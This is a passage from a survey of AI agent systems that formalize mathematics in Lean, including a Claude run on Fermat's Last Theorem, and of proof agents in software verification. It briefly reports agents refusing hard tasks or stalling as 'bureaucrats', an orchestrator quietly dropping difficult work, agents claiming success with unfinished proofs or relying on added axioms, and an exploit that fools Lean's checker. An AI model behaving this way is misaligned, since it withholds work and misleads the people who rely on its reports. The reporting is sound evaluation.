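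*Tangential goals.* Grinberg's book mentions Kasteleyn's formula, which counts the ways to tile a board with dominoes, without proving it. RepoProver's agents had instructions to skip such results, but they started building the theory needed to prove it anyway. After one agent wrote the statement with a `sorry`, the system treated it as a gap for others to fill. AutoformBot keeps a list of the book's targets separate from its task graph. After each merge, a supervisor checks the targets that the change affected, and another agent creates small repair tasks for those that fail. Workers may also declare a result as an axiom if the book doesn't prove it.

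RepoProver merged changes one at a time. At busy times, the main branch had often changed before an agent's change reached the front of the queue, so the agent had to fix its change and queue again. Some agents gave up and filed issues, which launched more maintainers and made the queue longer. AutoformBot instead builds waiting changes together. If the build fails, it repeatedly halves the batch to find the change responsible, then rejects that change and accepts the ones before it.

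Rules like these can also be too strict. When Gloeckle and colleagues required agents to document what was blocking them, some became "LLM bureaucrats" that mostly explained why their work had to wait for a distant issue. With looser rules, agents took more initiative but duplicated more code. The group advises starting with loose rules, when there is plenty of independent work, and tightening them towards the end.

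### What the extra structure added

Rammal and colleagues tested AutoformBot's parts on Richard Stanley's lecture notes on algebraic combinatorics, which have 39 targets. Each version of AutoformBot used Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same budget of 600 million price-weighted tokens.

| Version | Targets completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 77% |
| Without the orchestrator's replanning | 64% |
| Without the agent that learns from failed tasks | 57% |
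| Without the supervisor that checks targets | 51% |

Each target accounts for about 2.6 percentage points, so the orchestrator's contribution was five statements in one short book. The version without replanning was the most efficient for roughly the first 100 million tokens and then got stuck. This resembles the results for single theorems, where the plain loop did well and additions to it helped only on the hardest problems.

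The choice of language model mattered more than any of these parts. In a separate test with one worker per task and twice the budget, the full system completed 92% of the targets with Claude Opus 4.6 and 46% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The orchestrator is the closest thing in these systems to a long-horizon agent, since it can run for up to 100,000 turns, while a worker can run for at most 250. Rammal and colleagues found that the orchestrator got worse over time. After dozens of planning rounds, it wrote vague tasks or quietly stopped assigning work on difficult targets. They got better results when other agents with narrower jobs and fresh contexts analyzed the failures.

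AutoformBot's main run covered 26 open-access books and lecture notes, with about a week for each. It formalized 2,855 of 4,007 target statements (71%) in about 484,000 lines of Lean. The result, called ATLAS, is presumably an earlier version of the Atlas library that Asher and Pellegrino counted at 1.8 million lines.

The system did not finish any book, and its results varied widely. It finished 175 of 177 statements in a course on real analysis, a subject Mathlib already covers well, using about 3 million tokens each. In a course on representations of Lie groups, it finished 74 of 185 at about 610 million tokens each, and that course used a quarter of all the tokens. The difficult statements often needed theory that neither Mathlib nor the book developed in detail. Some workers refused to start such tasks, arguing that they were too hard.

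How much a high completion rate means also depends on how the work was checked. After a worker's change passed review, three language-model judges scored each finished statement, one for faithfulness to the book, one for the integrity of the proof and one for code quality. Mathematicians who know Lean independently reviewed the formalization of Stanley's notes and found most of it sound, except for the two hardest statements, whose proofs relied on axioms the agents had added. Rammal and colleagues say ATLAS is still worse overall than Lean code written by experts, but estimate that it cost less per line.

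### M2F fixes the statements first

RepoProver lets its agents correct statements throughout a project. *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system that works in two stages. The first stage splits a text into small blocks, orders them by their dependencies, and writes a Lean statement for each, with `sorry` in place of the proof. It repairs these until the whole project compiles. The second stage fills in the proofs and may not change any statement.

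In both stages, M2F keeps an edit only if it reduces the number of compilation errors in the file, or leaves that number unchanged and reduces a second count. The second count is the number of errors near the edit in the first stage, and the number of remaining `sorry`s in the second. M2F therefore undoes an edit that fills five `sorry`s but introduces one new error. This rule prevents an agent from slowly damaging a file over a long run, but it also rules out temporary steps backwards, such as breaking a file in order to reorganize it.

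In about three weeks, M2F turned 479 pages into 153,853 lines of Lean with 4,116 declarations. The pages came from a real analysis textbook, the first part of a convex analysis textbook and some research papers. Every project compiled, and the second stage filled all 875 proof gaps. Gloeckle and colleagues point out that Mathlib already covers much of the material in the two textbooks, so this result doesn't show that M2F is better than AutoformBot.

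In tests of the second stage on sample sections, M2F filled between 45% and 64% of the gaps with a single attempt per proof. When it could revise using only Lean's error messages, it filled every gap in the real analysis sample but only 14% in the sample from the research papers. The full version, which also uses the open goal and rewrites its plan after repeated failures, filled every gap in all the samples.

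The check between the two stages is crucial because the agent can't repair a wrong statement in the second stage. Wang and colleagues had a domain expert compare every theorem and lemma with its source passage, and all of them passed. They didn't use language models for the final check because a model that reviews another model's statements may make the same mistakes. In RepoProver, language models did most of this checking, and the researchers inspected only some important statements by hand.

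### The Stacks Project

The largest claim is that agents from the company Axiom Math have formalized the Stacks Project, as Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* (TechCrunch, November 2026). The Stacks Project is an online reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields that Johan de Jong started in 2005 and many mathematicians have extended. The company says the agents turned about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean.

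Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom Math says the company imposed a partial hierarchy on the agents, within which they found their own tasks and worked on them in parallel. This arrangement is looser than AutoformBot's graph. Axiom Math also trained its own models, and one of its Lean experts taught the agents what good code looks like, at least at the start.

All the figures come from the company, and Mehta quotes no outside expert who has examined the code. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* repeats the numbers and credits TechCrunch. Axiom Math's list of publications runs to October 2026 and doesn't include the project, possibly because the list is older than the announcement. Several entries on the list state that a Lean proof assumes certain published results. Mehta doesn't say whether the Stacks formalization makes such assumptions, and gives no cost, running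 time or number of agents.

The table compares the project's size with that of the other three:

| Project | Source pages | Lines of Lean | Lines per page | Who checked the statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2F | 479 | 153,853 | about 320 | experts, for every theorem and lemma |
| RepoProver | about 500 | 130,000 | about 260 | AI reviewers, with human spot checks |
| AutoformBot | about 4,100 | 484,000 | about 120 | AI judges, with experts for one book |
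| Axiom Math | 7,654 | 16 million | about 2,100 | not reported |

AutoformBot's figure is low partly because the system left 29% of its targets unfinished and the count excludes comments and blank lines. The Stacks Project needed about eight times as many lines per page as Grinberg's textbook. Algebraic geometry may need more code because Mathlib has less to build on in that area, but the code could also be repetitive. Anyone who wants to use the library will care more about whether its definitions work well in new proofs, which only other people's projects can test.

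### Decisions that people still made

People chose the books, and the choice affects the results. Gloeckle and colleagues picked Grinberg's textbook because a formalization could start directly from Mathlib, which contains little of the book's material. The book also proves almost everything it uses and is in the public domain. They argue that future systems should also work through suitable books. Rammal and colleagues say people are still needed to put the books in a sensible order and reconcile their conventions. They formalized each ATLAS book as a separate project, so nothing yet guarantees that two of the books define the same object in compatible ways.

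The agents wrote nearly all the Lean definitions, but they started from definitions that a textbook author had worked out. The sphere-packing team had a harder task because it designed its own formal definitions of packings and density. People had the most control over formal statements in M2F, where an expert could keep a bad theorem from reaching the second stage.

People also wrote the acceptance rules. In AutoformBot, a statement passes if each of the three judges gives it at least 3 points out of 5. A judge that calls a difference from the book "significant" can give the statement at most 2 points for faithfulness. The researchers also decided to stop work on a book once each new success required exponentially more computing, so ATLAS's 71% depends on their budget as well as the agents' ability.

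Accounts differ on how much people intervened in the RepoProver run. Rammal and colleagues describe the project as free of human intervention, but Gloeckle and colleagues, who ran it, report that they watched it live and stepped in. A handful of times, they changed prompts and review rules or added new kinds of agents. They also stopped the system a few times and had separate agents investigate what was blocking the remaining targets, sometimes pushing those agents to look further. They acted mostly as project managers, deliberately stayed out of the mathematics, and consider their input negligible, but one of their interventions preceded a clear rise in the share of successful runs near the end. People intervened less with AutoformBot. For some books they did nothing during the run, and for others they sent a few general messages a day, such as advice to split a hard task into lemmas.

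## The eleven-day formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem

A library like AutoformBot's can be useful even with some proofs missing, but a single gap in the proof of a large theorem, or in any result it relies on, leaves the theorem unproved. Between 7 and 17 August 2026, a team of Claude agents at Anthropic closed every gap in a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

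Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after Richard Taylor helped him repair a gap in an earlier version. Mathematicians expected a formal version to take years. Kevin Buzzard has led a formalization project since 2024, with funding until September 2029, according to the project's own description, Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*. Its goal for 2029 is only to derive the theorem from results known by the end of the 1980s, which the project assumes for now, according to the *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*.

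The most detailed account of the Claude run is Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with excerpts from Claude's reasoning. Anthropic is reporting on its own model, Claude chose most of the excerpts, and the company did not independently verify their mathematical claims. The excerpts are good evidence that the agents did certain things at least once, but weak evidence of how often. The proof itself is public, so these doubts don't apply to it.

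### What the agents had to prove

It is enough to rule out exponents that are odd primes, because Fermat himself settled n = 4 and every larger exponent is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime. Suppose aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for such a prime p. Gerhard Frey's idea was to use the three numbers to build an elliptic curve, a curve with a cubic equation whose points one can add together:

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

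The proof derives a contradiction from this curve using three deep results. Barry Mazur's work shows that a structure attached to the curve, its mod p Galois representation, doesn't break into smaller pieces. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, which means it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. Every modular form has a level, a whole number that roughly measures its complexity. Kenneth Ribet's theorem shows that this form can be replaced with one of level 2. No form of the required kind exists at level 2, so the numbers a, b and c can't exist either.

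Wiles's part of the proof has to start from a representation already known to be modular. The Langlands–Tunnell theorem supplies one at the prime 3, and if 3 doesn't work for a particular curve, the argument switches to the prime 5. The agents followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's well-known exposition of this 1990s argument. They proved the deep theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs.

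### Why the first attempts failed

Claude's first attempts did not get this far. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success, then quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts failed or how long they took, but those attempts supplied about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof, which is roughly 700,000 lines, or five times the length of RepoProver's whole textbook. The eleven days therefore cover only the successful run, and the whole project took longer.

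The successful run used Prove2Me, an open platform that Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, had developed with his group at Columbia University. Its main design decision is to store each theorem's statement separately from its proofs (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Prove2Me*). In an ordinary Lean project, a change to one file makes Lean recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof changed. This recompiling is one reason RepoProver's merge queue became so slow. On Prove2Me, an agent that wants to use a theorem imports only the file with its statement, so a new proof doesn't force anyone else to recompile.

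The separation also lets agents use a theorem before anyone has proved it. Chen and colleagues call a proof that imports unproved theorems a proof-sketch. Other agents write similar sketches inside a single proof, but on Prove2Me the imported theorems become public tasks that any agent can take. The imports form a dependency graph of the whole project, and agents pick open statements at its frontier. Once agents have proved everything a theorem depends on, the platform marks the theorem as proved, then applies the same rule to the theorems that depend on it.

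Anthropic says the graph particularly helped reduce the effects of memory degradation. An agent that had lost track of the project could check the graph to see what was finished and what was still open.

Every statement on the platform also has a description in ordinary language, which agents can search. The instructions tell them to search before adding anything and to reuse an existing theorem if there is one. According to Anthropic, this led to a simpler proof.

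DAPLab concludes from the Fermat run that the environment agents work in matters as much as the model. The run is fairly good evidence that the environment matters, since Claude failed at the same theorem without the platform. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether the failed attempts used the same model and budget, and the successful run could build on what they left behind. The run also doesn't show that the environment matters as much as the model, because nobody tried a weaker model on the platform.

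In an earlier project on the Prove2Me platform, six agents formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms, a topic in decision-making under uncertainty, in 13 days. They wrote 151,000 lines using two consumer subscriptions that cost about $400 in total. RepoProver's textbook formalization was slightly shorter and cost about $100,000, but Chen and colleagues point out that subscription prices and metered prices aren't comparable. The Prove2Me projects also used newer models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the platform from that of the models.

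### One card from statement to acceptance

Prove2Me's unit of work is a card, which holds one theorem statement and, once the platform accepts a proof, that proof. One card from the second day concerns points of order 19. A point on an elliptic curve has order 19 if 19 is the smallest positive number of copies of it that add up to zero. Mazur proved that no elliptic curve with rational coefficients has a rational point of this order, and the agents proved this case as part of their work on his theorem.

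A curve with such a point would give two rational numbers that satisfy a complicated polynomial equation. A known map turns any solution of that equation into a rational point on one particular elliptic curve, y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15. This curve has only three rational points, and one of them is the point at infinity, so there are very few cases left to exclude. One of the cards states that there are no others. In simplified Lean, it would look like this:

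```lean
theorem rational_points (x y : ℚ)
    (h : y ^ 2 + y = x ^ 3 + x ^ 2 - 9 * x - 15) :
    x = 5 ∧ (y = 9 ∨ y = -10) := by
  sorry
```

The agent that writes a card also supplies the card's imports and a plain-language description. The platform publishes the card if it compiles, but compiling shows only that the statement is well formed.

In the Fermat run, other agents usually did a quick check that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. At 3:13 a.m. on 8 August, Claude did this for several cards about order 19. It put x = 5 into the equation with y = 9 and then y = −10, and got 90 on both sides each time. For the claim that no other points exist, it relied on published work by John Cremona, who has classified many elliptic curves. It also worked through the algebra of the map and noted that one denominator must not be zero.

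To prove a card, an agent submits a separate Lean file containing a theorem named `solution` with the same statement as the card. The platform compiles the file, checks that the two statements match, and rejects it if it contains a `sorry` or a new axiom. An agent that thinks a card is false can submit a proof of its negation. Chen and colleagues describe an agent in another project that disproved a lemma this way, after which the lemma's author posted a new version with the missing boundary condition.

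Agents can't edit a published statement, so it can't change after other proofs have come to rely on it. But fixing even a small mistake means posting a new card and redoing the sketches that used the old one. Some statements seem to have needed several rounds of this, since one of Claude's messages refers to a card as "P2 v6".

The agents finished the order-19 case later that day. Accepting one proof often allows the platform to accept others. On the tenth day, for example, it accepted a 7,300-line proof by Claude at 2:16 p.m. An existing sketch had reduced a more general statement to the card Claude had proved, so the general statement immediately became a theorem. Another agent's card that depended on it closed four minutes later.

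### The run in figures

Dozens of agents worked in parallel, running on an internal Anthropic research model that the company describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They wrote about six billion tokens, more than ten times as many as RepoProver wrote for its textbook.

The final theorem depends on 29,511 cards, and the agents proved about 800 others that it doesn't use. The proof files also contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas that no other file can import. The proof has about 13 million lines of Lean, not counting Mathlib.

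About 2.5 million of those lines are boilerplate, generated text that fixes Lean's settings at the top of each file so that a proof keeps working. The remaining 10.5 million include a lot of repetition. Anthropic later asked Claude to assess the proof, and Claude found that about a fifth of all lines in the proof files were exact copies of declarations elsewhere. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Agents could not avoid this by searching the cards, because a lemma inside one card's proof cannot be used in the others. This isolation let dozens of agents work without interfering with each other, but it is probably the main reason the proof is so long.

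The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth, and they proved about two-thirds of the total in the last few days. Someone who followed only the famous theorems would have greatly underestimated this progress, because most of them were finished on the last day. The agents completed the part of Mazur's work they needed on the fifth day and Langlands–Tunnell on the morning of the eleventh. They had also finished large pieces of Ribet's theorem and the main step of Wiles's argument, but both stayed open until 10:00 that night. The platform then accepted the proof of the last open card and within seconds marked both results and Fermat's Last Theorem as proved.

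### Estimates of weeks that became hours

The agents kept a shared plan with estimates of how long each part would take, and several of these estimates were far too long.

| Task | Estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of Mazur's argument | 1–3 weeks, on the morning of day 5 | finished at about 9:40 that evening |
| A difficult step in Langlands–Tunnell | weeks, at noon on day 10 | closed in 2 hours 16 minutes |
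| Building the whole proof as one Lean project | about a week, on the evening of day 11 | done within two days |

Claude explained the Langlands–Tunnell step by saying that a proof it had written a few days earlier already contained the hard part in another form. More generally, the agents may have based their estimates on how long such work takes people, since most of the written record describes that.

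The agents also underestimated how long some work would take. On the fourth day, one agent estimated that a lemma would take a few days. Claude checked the lemma and found that, as stated, it required Ribet's theorem, which the plan estimated would take months. Claude also saw that the full lemma was unnecessary for the Frey curve, because a direct calculation with the exponent of 2 gives the required fact.

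The agents sometimes gave up on good ideas because of the work they required. On the ninth day, Claude found an elegant way to prove a divisibility fact by counting the zeros of a function on a circle. The project had no theorem that counted zeros with the right multiplicities, so Claude went back to its original, less elegant plan. A person writing a library might well have built the missing theory because others could use it later.

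### How the agents caught each other's mistakes

On the third day, an agent planned a proof that assumed the coefficients of certain series have bounded denominators. Another agent pointed out the mistake. The first one checked an example, found that the denominators contain higher and higher powers of p, and dropped the plan. It kept the statement it wanted to prove, noting that it might still be true.

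The agents could recover quickly from a false statement. On the ninth day, they discovered at 10:10 a.m. that a statement in one branch was false as written. They corrected it and had proved everything in that branch by 12:54 p.m.

Reviewers made errors as well. On the morning of the last day, Claude admitted that it had approved a false lemma. Before anyone tried to prove the lemma, another agent had found a counterexample by calculating a case that Claude had only reasoned about.

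A more serious mistake came to light at 8:25 that evening, about an hour and a half before the proof was complete. Claude had approved a lemma whose argument concluded that two maps were equal because they became equal after multiplication by a number r. Cancelling r isn't always valid. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 2 × 3 and 2 × 9 both give 6, although 3 and 9 are different. The step would have been correct for maps that respect the addition of points on a curve, but the lemma allowed maps that don't. When another agent objected, Claude reread its review, found two errors in it, and decided to post a correction promptly. Less than three hours earlier, a Claude agent had made a similar cancellation mistake in its own work and noticed it at once.

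None of these mistakes could have made the final theorem false, because a branch that needs a false lemma can't be completed. The reviews were valuable because they saved time. Anthropic says the reviews caught several false statements early, but doesn't say how many the provers had to discover later. All the reviewers ran on the same model, so they were likely to miss the same mistakes.

### How the agents reported success

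When the platform marked the final theorem as proved, several agents saw the change within minutes. One compared the new status with an older reading that still showed the theorem as open, and told itself not to jump to conclusions. Others queried the platform directly before reporting anything.

At 10:25 pm, someone on the team asked in the group chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. Claude decided not to overstate the result. It explained that "proved" on Prove2Me meant every card had a checked proof, assuming the statements the proof imported. Until the team had recompiled everything outside the platform, the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

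This contrasts sharply with the Claude Code behaviour that led Freer to write his instructions, when the agent would announce success with `sorry`s still in its files. Claude picked most of the excerpts and might well have picked flattering ones, so it's hard to generalize from them. The caution was justified, though, because checks of single cards can miss a circular argument. If the proof of A assumes B and the proof of B assumes A, both proofs pass their own checks, but neither statement is proved.

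### The recheck

The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 cards from source outside the platform. The day after, it built the whole proof as a single Lean project. The build fails if the project contains a `sorry` or if the final theorem depends on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. The build also derives Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version.

The list of axioms is important because Lean can appear to accept an invalid proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a tiny Lean "proof" of the same theorem that gets the editor's check marks by exploiting a mismatch between two ways Lean evaluates strings. Printing its axioms shows a fourth in addition to the standard three, which amounts to trusting Lean's compiler.

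Anthropic then ran two outside tools. Comparator confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the intended statement and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. Nanoda, the independent kernel that Sutherland later used on the Riemann proof, accepted every declaration. Both tools were independent of the platform, but the people running them worked for Anthropic. Buzzard, who is outside the company, also compiled the code and ran comparator himself, on a sufficiently powerful machine that Anthropic gave him access to. Compiling the proof takes nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, even on 96 processor cores.

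Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually easy to check in this way, because its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. The agents wrote thousands of definitions for the proof, some deliberately narrow, but none appears in the final statement. A mistake in one of them could have blocked the proof but could not have changed what it proves. The statements of most modern theorems depend on specialized definitions, and if agents write those, people have to check them too.

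### What people did

People chose the theorem, built the platform and the harness, and decided to switch to Prove2Me after the earlier attempts failed. They wrote the one-line statement of the goal and, according to Anthropic, no other Lean and no mathematics. During the run, Peng occasionally gave high-level instructions, such as to prioritize the Jacobian construction or to finish Mazur's theorem soon, and others sometimes offered encouragement. The excerpts include a human reviewer's remark about which of Mazur's arguments the agents had followed, so at least one person was reading the mathematics during the run. The announcement and timeline don't make clear who chose the 1990s route.

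This is much less direction than the sphere-packing or Brascamp–Lieb formalizations received, and probably about as much as the AutoformBot runs received, in which people sent a few general messages a day. But the instructions about priorities are a kind of planning, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were.

The agents also relied on earlier human work. The opening reduction follows the blueprint of Buzzard's project, and the agents adapted 106 of the proof's 60,474 files from that project and from an earlier formalization called flt-regular. Though few, these files were important. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, Buzzard explains that the agents' version of Mazur's argument works only for primes p of at least 17. flt-regular had already dealt with the smaller exponents, because it covers all "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37. The agents also adapted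 parts of the machinery for Wiles's argument from Buzzard's project. The whole proof builds on Mathlib and follows a published exposition by specialists.

### What Buzzard thinks it shows

Buzzard is the best-placed outside judge because he has spent years on the same problem. He calls the result extraordinary but says it tells mathematicians essentially nothing new about Fermat's Last Theorem. He was already 99.9% sure that the existing proof was right, and as far as he can tell the agents faithfully followed the early literature.

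Buzzard thinks the important result is that agents can now formalize thousands of pages of research literature in eleven days. He expects people to start formalizing new research as it appears, which would make refereeing much less painful. He is particularly interested in the Langlands program, a large area of number theory, because some of its papers assume results that are "known to the experts" and formalization would show exactly what each argument assumes.

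He also told Anthropic that AI-written formalizations are now robust enough to build on, and gave the many layers of this proof as evidence. Within the project, agents did build on one another's theorems for eleven days, but it is less clear that other people can build on the proof. According to Claude's own assessment, written about two weeks after the run, updating from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 required individual repairs to 5,672 proof files (19% of the total). Anthropic removed the comments before publication because the agents had mixed mathematics with bookkeeping in them. The named theorems are also too narrow for general use, and the project's documentation has a warning against citing them as formalizations of the classical results.

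Claude concluded that Mathlib couldn't accept the code as it is. Over 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, and Mathlib requires contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them. Mathlib also had more than 2,600 proposed changes already waiting in mid-2026. Claude suggested that people could rewrite the most useful parts, such as the theory of modular curves, using the agents' files as a reference.

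Buzzard's own project therefore continues. The agents went further with the proof itself than he had promised his funders, since he had planned only to reduce the theorem to results from the 1980s. But he also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document that lets people explore the modern proof, which takes a different route. He is still working on the Mathlib additions, and he thinks Anthropic is unlikely to write such a document. He received £1 million for five years of work and wonders whether the company spent more than that in eleven days. Anthropic has published the number of tokens used but not the cost.

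## Proof agents in software verification

Fermat's Last Theorem has a one-line statement, and the agents that formalized it had a published proof to follow. A program usually has neither, so someone has to write down exactly what it should do and work out why the code does it. Programmers also keep changing the code, which can break a finished proof.

### Facts the agent has to invent

A program's specification is the statement to be proved about it. For a function that sorts a list of numbers, the specification requires that the output be in order and that it be a permutation of the input, meaning that each number occurs as often as before. Both requirements are necessary, because a function that always returns an empty list satisfies the first, and one that returns its input unchanged satisfies the second.

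Insertion sort goes through the list from left to right and moves each number left, one swap at a time, until the number before it is no larger. Suppose the list is 2, 5, 8, 3. The first three numbers are already in order, so only the 3 has to move. The program swaps it with the 8, giving 2, 5, 3, 8, then with the 5, giving 2, 3, 5, 8, and stops because 2 is smaller than 3.

A proof has to cover lists of every length, so it can't follow the swaps one by one. It needs a loop invariant, a fact that is true when the loop starts and stays true after every round, including the last. The permutation part is easy, because swapping two numbers never adds or removes one. The order is harder. Halfway through, the numbers handled so far can be out of order, as in 2, 5, 3, 8, so the obvious invariant, that they are in order, fails.

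A second attempt at the invariant is that these numbers are in order if you ignore the one that is moving. This is true in every round, but it is too weak. When the loop stops, the moving number is at least as large as its left neighbour, but the invariant doesn't rule out that it is larger than its right neighbour. An agent would be left with a goal it can't prove, even though the program is correct. The invariant that works adds that the moving number is no larger than any number it has passed. Every swap preserves this because the program only swaps when the left neighbour is larger.

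The last fact appears neither in the code nor in the specification, so the agent has to invent it. Small changes to the code can also require new invariants. Suppose a programmer speeds up the function by taking the 3 out, copying larger numbers one place to the right, and writing the 3 back at the end. After the first copy, the list is 2, 5, 8, 8. The function still sorts correctly and its specification is the same, but the list is no longer a permutation of the input during the loop, so the easy part of the old proof fails.

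Verification tools split the work into proof obligations, separate statements that together imply the specification. According to *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025), automatic solvers can handle simple obligations, such as basic arithmetic, but harder ones, such as those that need sophisticated induction, require human guidance. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern for AI provers, in which most obligations are routine but a few depend on finding something like the right invariant and often determine whether the whole proof succeeds. Programs also have their own data types and definitions, so a library like Mathlib helps less than it does in mathematics.

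### Agents and earlier tools on single proofs

RAIN, an agent for Rocq, adds two steps to the usual loop. When a proof fails, RAIN looks up the goal and hypotheses at that point, because Rocq's command-line error doesn't show what remained to prove. Rocq also stops at the first error, so RAIN temporarily skips the failing branch to find up to two more errors.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested RAIN on 100 randomly chosen theorems from CoqStoq, a benchmark of real open-source Rocq projects. They compared it with PALM, which generates whole proofs and repairs them with fixed rules. On the 93 theorems that PALM could process, RAIN solved 84 in one attempt each, while PALM solved 61 with up to 40 attempts each, using the same language model. On another benchmark of 71 theorems, RAIN solved 68, while Cobblestone, which reuses the parts of a failed proof that work, solved 38 with three times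 the time limit.

However, a single RAIN attempt used about 3 million tokens per theorem on average. ReCent-Prover, another recent tool, reportedly proved 69% of a different CoqStoq sample with about 67,000 tokens per theorem. RAIN's advantage over earlier tools therefore probably comes partly from using more compute.

RAIN has a much smaller advantage over general coding agents. With ten attempts per theorem and the inexpensive model DeepSeek-v4-flash, RAIN solved 94 of the 100 CoqStoq theorems and Claude Code solved 93. On the theorems both could solve, RAIN cost 1.4 cents per attempt, about half as much as Claude Code. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI's Codex solved 96 and RAIN 95. The extra feedback helped more with a weaker model, Qwen3.5-Flash, where 37% of RAIN's attempts succeeded compared with 24% of Claude Code's. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the full version of RAIN solved only three more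 theorems than a version without either addition, but it cost about a quarter less.

Agents also did better in experiments in Lean. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) describes an early test on 183 tasks from the VERINA benchmark, in which provers received a correct program and its specification. Numina-Lean-Agent proved 159, Claude Code with Freer's Lean instructions 136, and Aristotle, a specialized search system, 132. Kimina-Prover, a model trained to write whole proofs, proved 34, though it had only one attempt and no feedback from Lean.

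Their main experiment used CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems. For each one, an agent has to turn a description in ordinary language into a formal specification, prove it equivalent to a reference specification, write the program and prove the program correct. In the benchmark's original evaluation, which used older models and a ten-minute limit, the best systems completed all the steps for only one problem. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 completed 59. Most of the remaining gap comes from flaws in the benchmark, since 80 of its reference specifications are arguably wrong. Two problems depend on open conjectures, one about the Collatz sequence and one about primes among the Fibonacci numbers.

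On the 78 problems whose specifications and other fixed parts were sound, Codex with GPT-5.4 wrote and proved a correct program for 72 and Claude Code for 70, with one attempt per problem. General coding agents no longer need a specialized prover for problems of this size.

### Deciding where to spend money

A large program can have hundreds of proof obligations, so the number of model calls per proof matters. CoCo-Prover, which Yao and colleagues built for Lean, is designed to use model calls only where they are useful. Like LEAP, it keeps a graph of goals and lemmas. Before each step, a language model, the router, chooses which goals to work on, how to approach them and how much reasoning to allow. It can use Lean's automatic tactics, which need no model calls, or run one of three agents to write a proof, propose a shared lemma, or find out why an earlier attempt failed.

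Yao and colleagues express the trade-off by scoring a run with total cost C as 1 − λC if it solves the task and −λC if it doesn't, where λ is a small positive number. Cost therefore mainly matters when options are about equally likely to succeed. The router can't calculate the best choice exactly, so it makes a judgement and revises its own rules as results come in. It considers the cost of the whole task, so an expensive step can be worthwhile. For example, if ten goals need the same fact and an agent would spend 30 cents rediscovering it each time, a shared lemma that costs a dollar saves two dollars.

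With GPT-5.6 Terra, CoCo-Prover proved all 161 CLEVER problems for about $100, or 62 cents each. Humanize, the strongest competing system, proved 157. On those 157, CoCo-Prover cost 31% less, but on AlgoVeri, a benchmark of classical algorithms, it saved only about 1%. Yao and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and ran each version on 30 problems. Removing the router raised the cost by 40%. Removing the agent that proposes lemmas raised it by 42% and reduced the number of problems solved from 30 to 27.

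The perfect CLEVER score is surprising, because when Sosso and colleagues ran Claude on the same benchmark, it flagged 42 of the reference specifications as making a proof impossible. Yao and colleagues may have used a corrected version of the benchmark. They also replaced the original programs with ones that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, which they checked by hand against the specifications.

Lwin's FORALL-LEAN-AGENT, the harness that solved all of PutnamBench, spends extra effort on checking and resubmitting proofs. Lwin tested it on 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, a collection of 500 proof obligations from 23 Lean repositories for projects such as compilers, type systems and circuit libraries. With GPT-5.6 Sol on low reasoning effort, the harness raised Codex's score from 93 to 100 and cut the total cost from $69 to $62. With Claude Fable 5, it solved the four tasks that Claude Code had missed, but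 more than doubled the cost.

These results include some retries, and Lwin didn't repeat the runs to see how much the scores vary. The choice of general agent can affect the score more than Lwin's additions to it. With the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenCode agent solved only 67 tasks, or 70 with Lwin's Lean tools.

### From one obligation to a whole repository

VeriSoftBench tasks come from real repositories, but each requires only a single proof inside a project that people have already organized. Lwin's results on VeriSoftBench are much better than the best scores on the research projects that Poiroux and colleagues used in 2025, though Lwin's models are also newer. Vero tasks are broader, since each can contain many obligations that share definitions and lemmas. Yao and colleagues used the 43 Vero tasks that require only proofs.

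The table compares general coding agents with systems built for proving that use the same language model. NTP4VC is a set of proof obligations generated from C and Why3 programs, and Yao and colleagues used 300 of these obligations.

| Benchmark | Model | General agent solved | Proof system solved | Cost, general agent → proof system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoqStoq, 100 theorems | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 93 | 94 (RAIN) | 2.8 → 1.4 cents per attempt |
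| CoqStoq, 100 theorems | GPT-5.4 | 96 | 95 (RAIN) | 62 → 52 cents per attempt |
| VeriSoftBench, 100 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93 | 100 (Lwin) | $69 → $62 in total |
| VeriSoftBench, 100 tasks | Claude Fable 5 | 96 | 100 (Lwin) | $157 → $350 in total |
| NTP4VC, 300 tasks | GPT-5.6 Terra | 256 | 268 (CoCo-Prover) | $187 → $162 for the 247 both solved |
| NTP4VC, 300 tasks | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 117 | 285 (CoCo-Prover) | $31 → $19 for the 117 both solved |
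| Vero, 43 tasks | GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | 23 (CoCo-Prover) | only one task in common |
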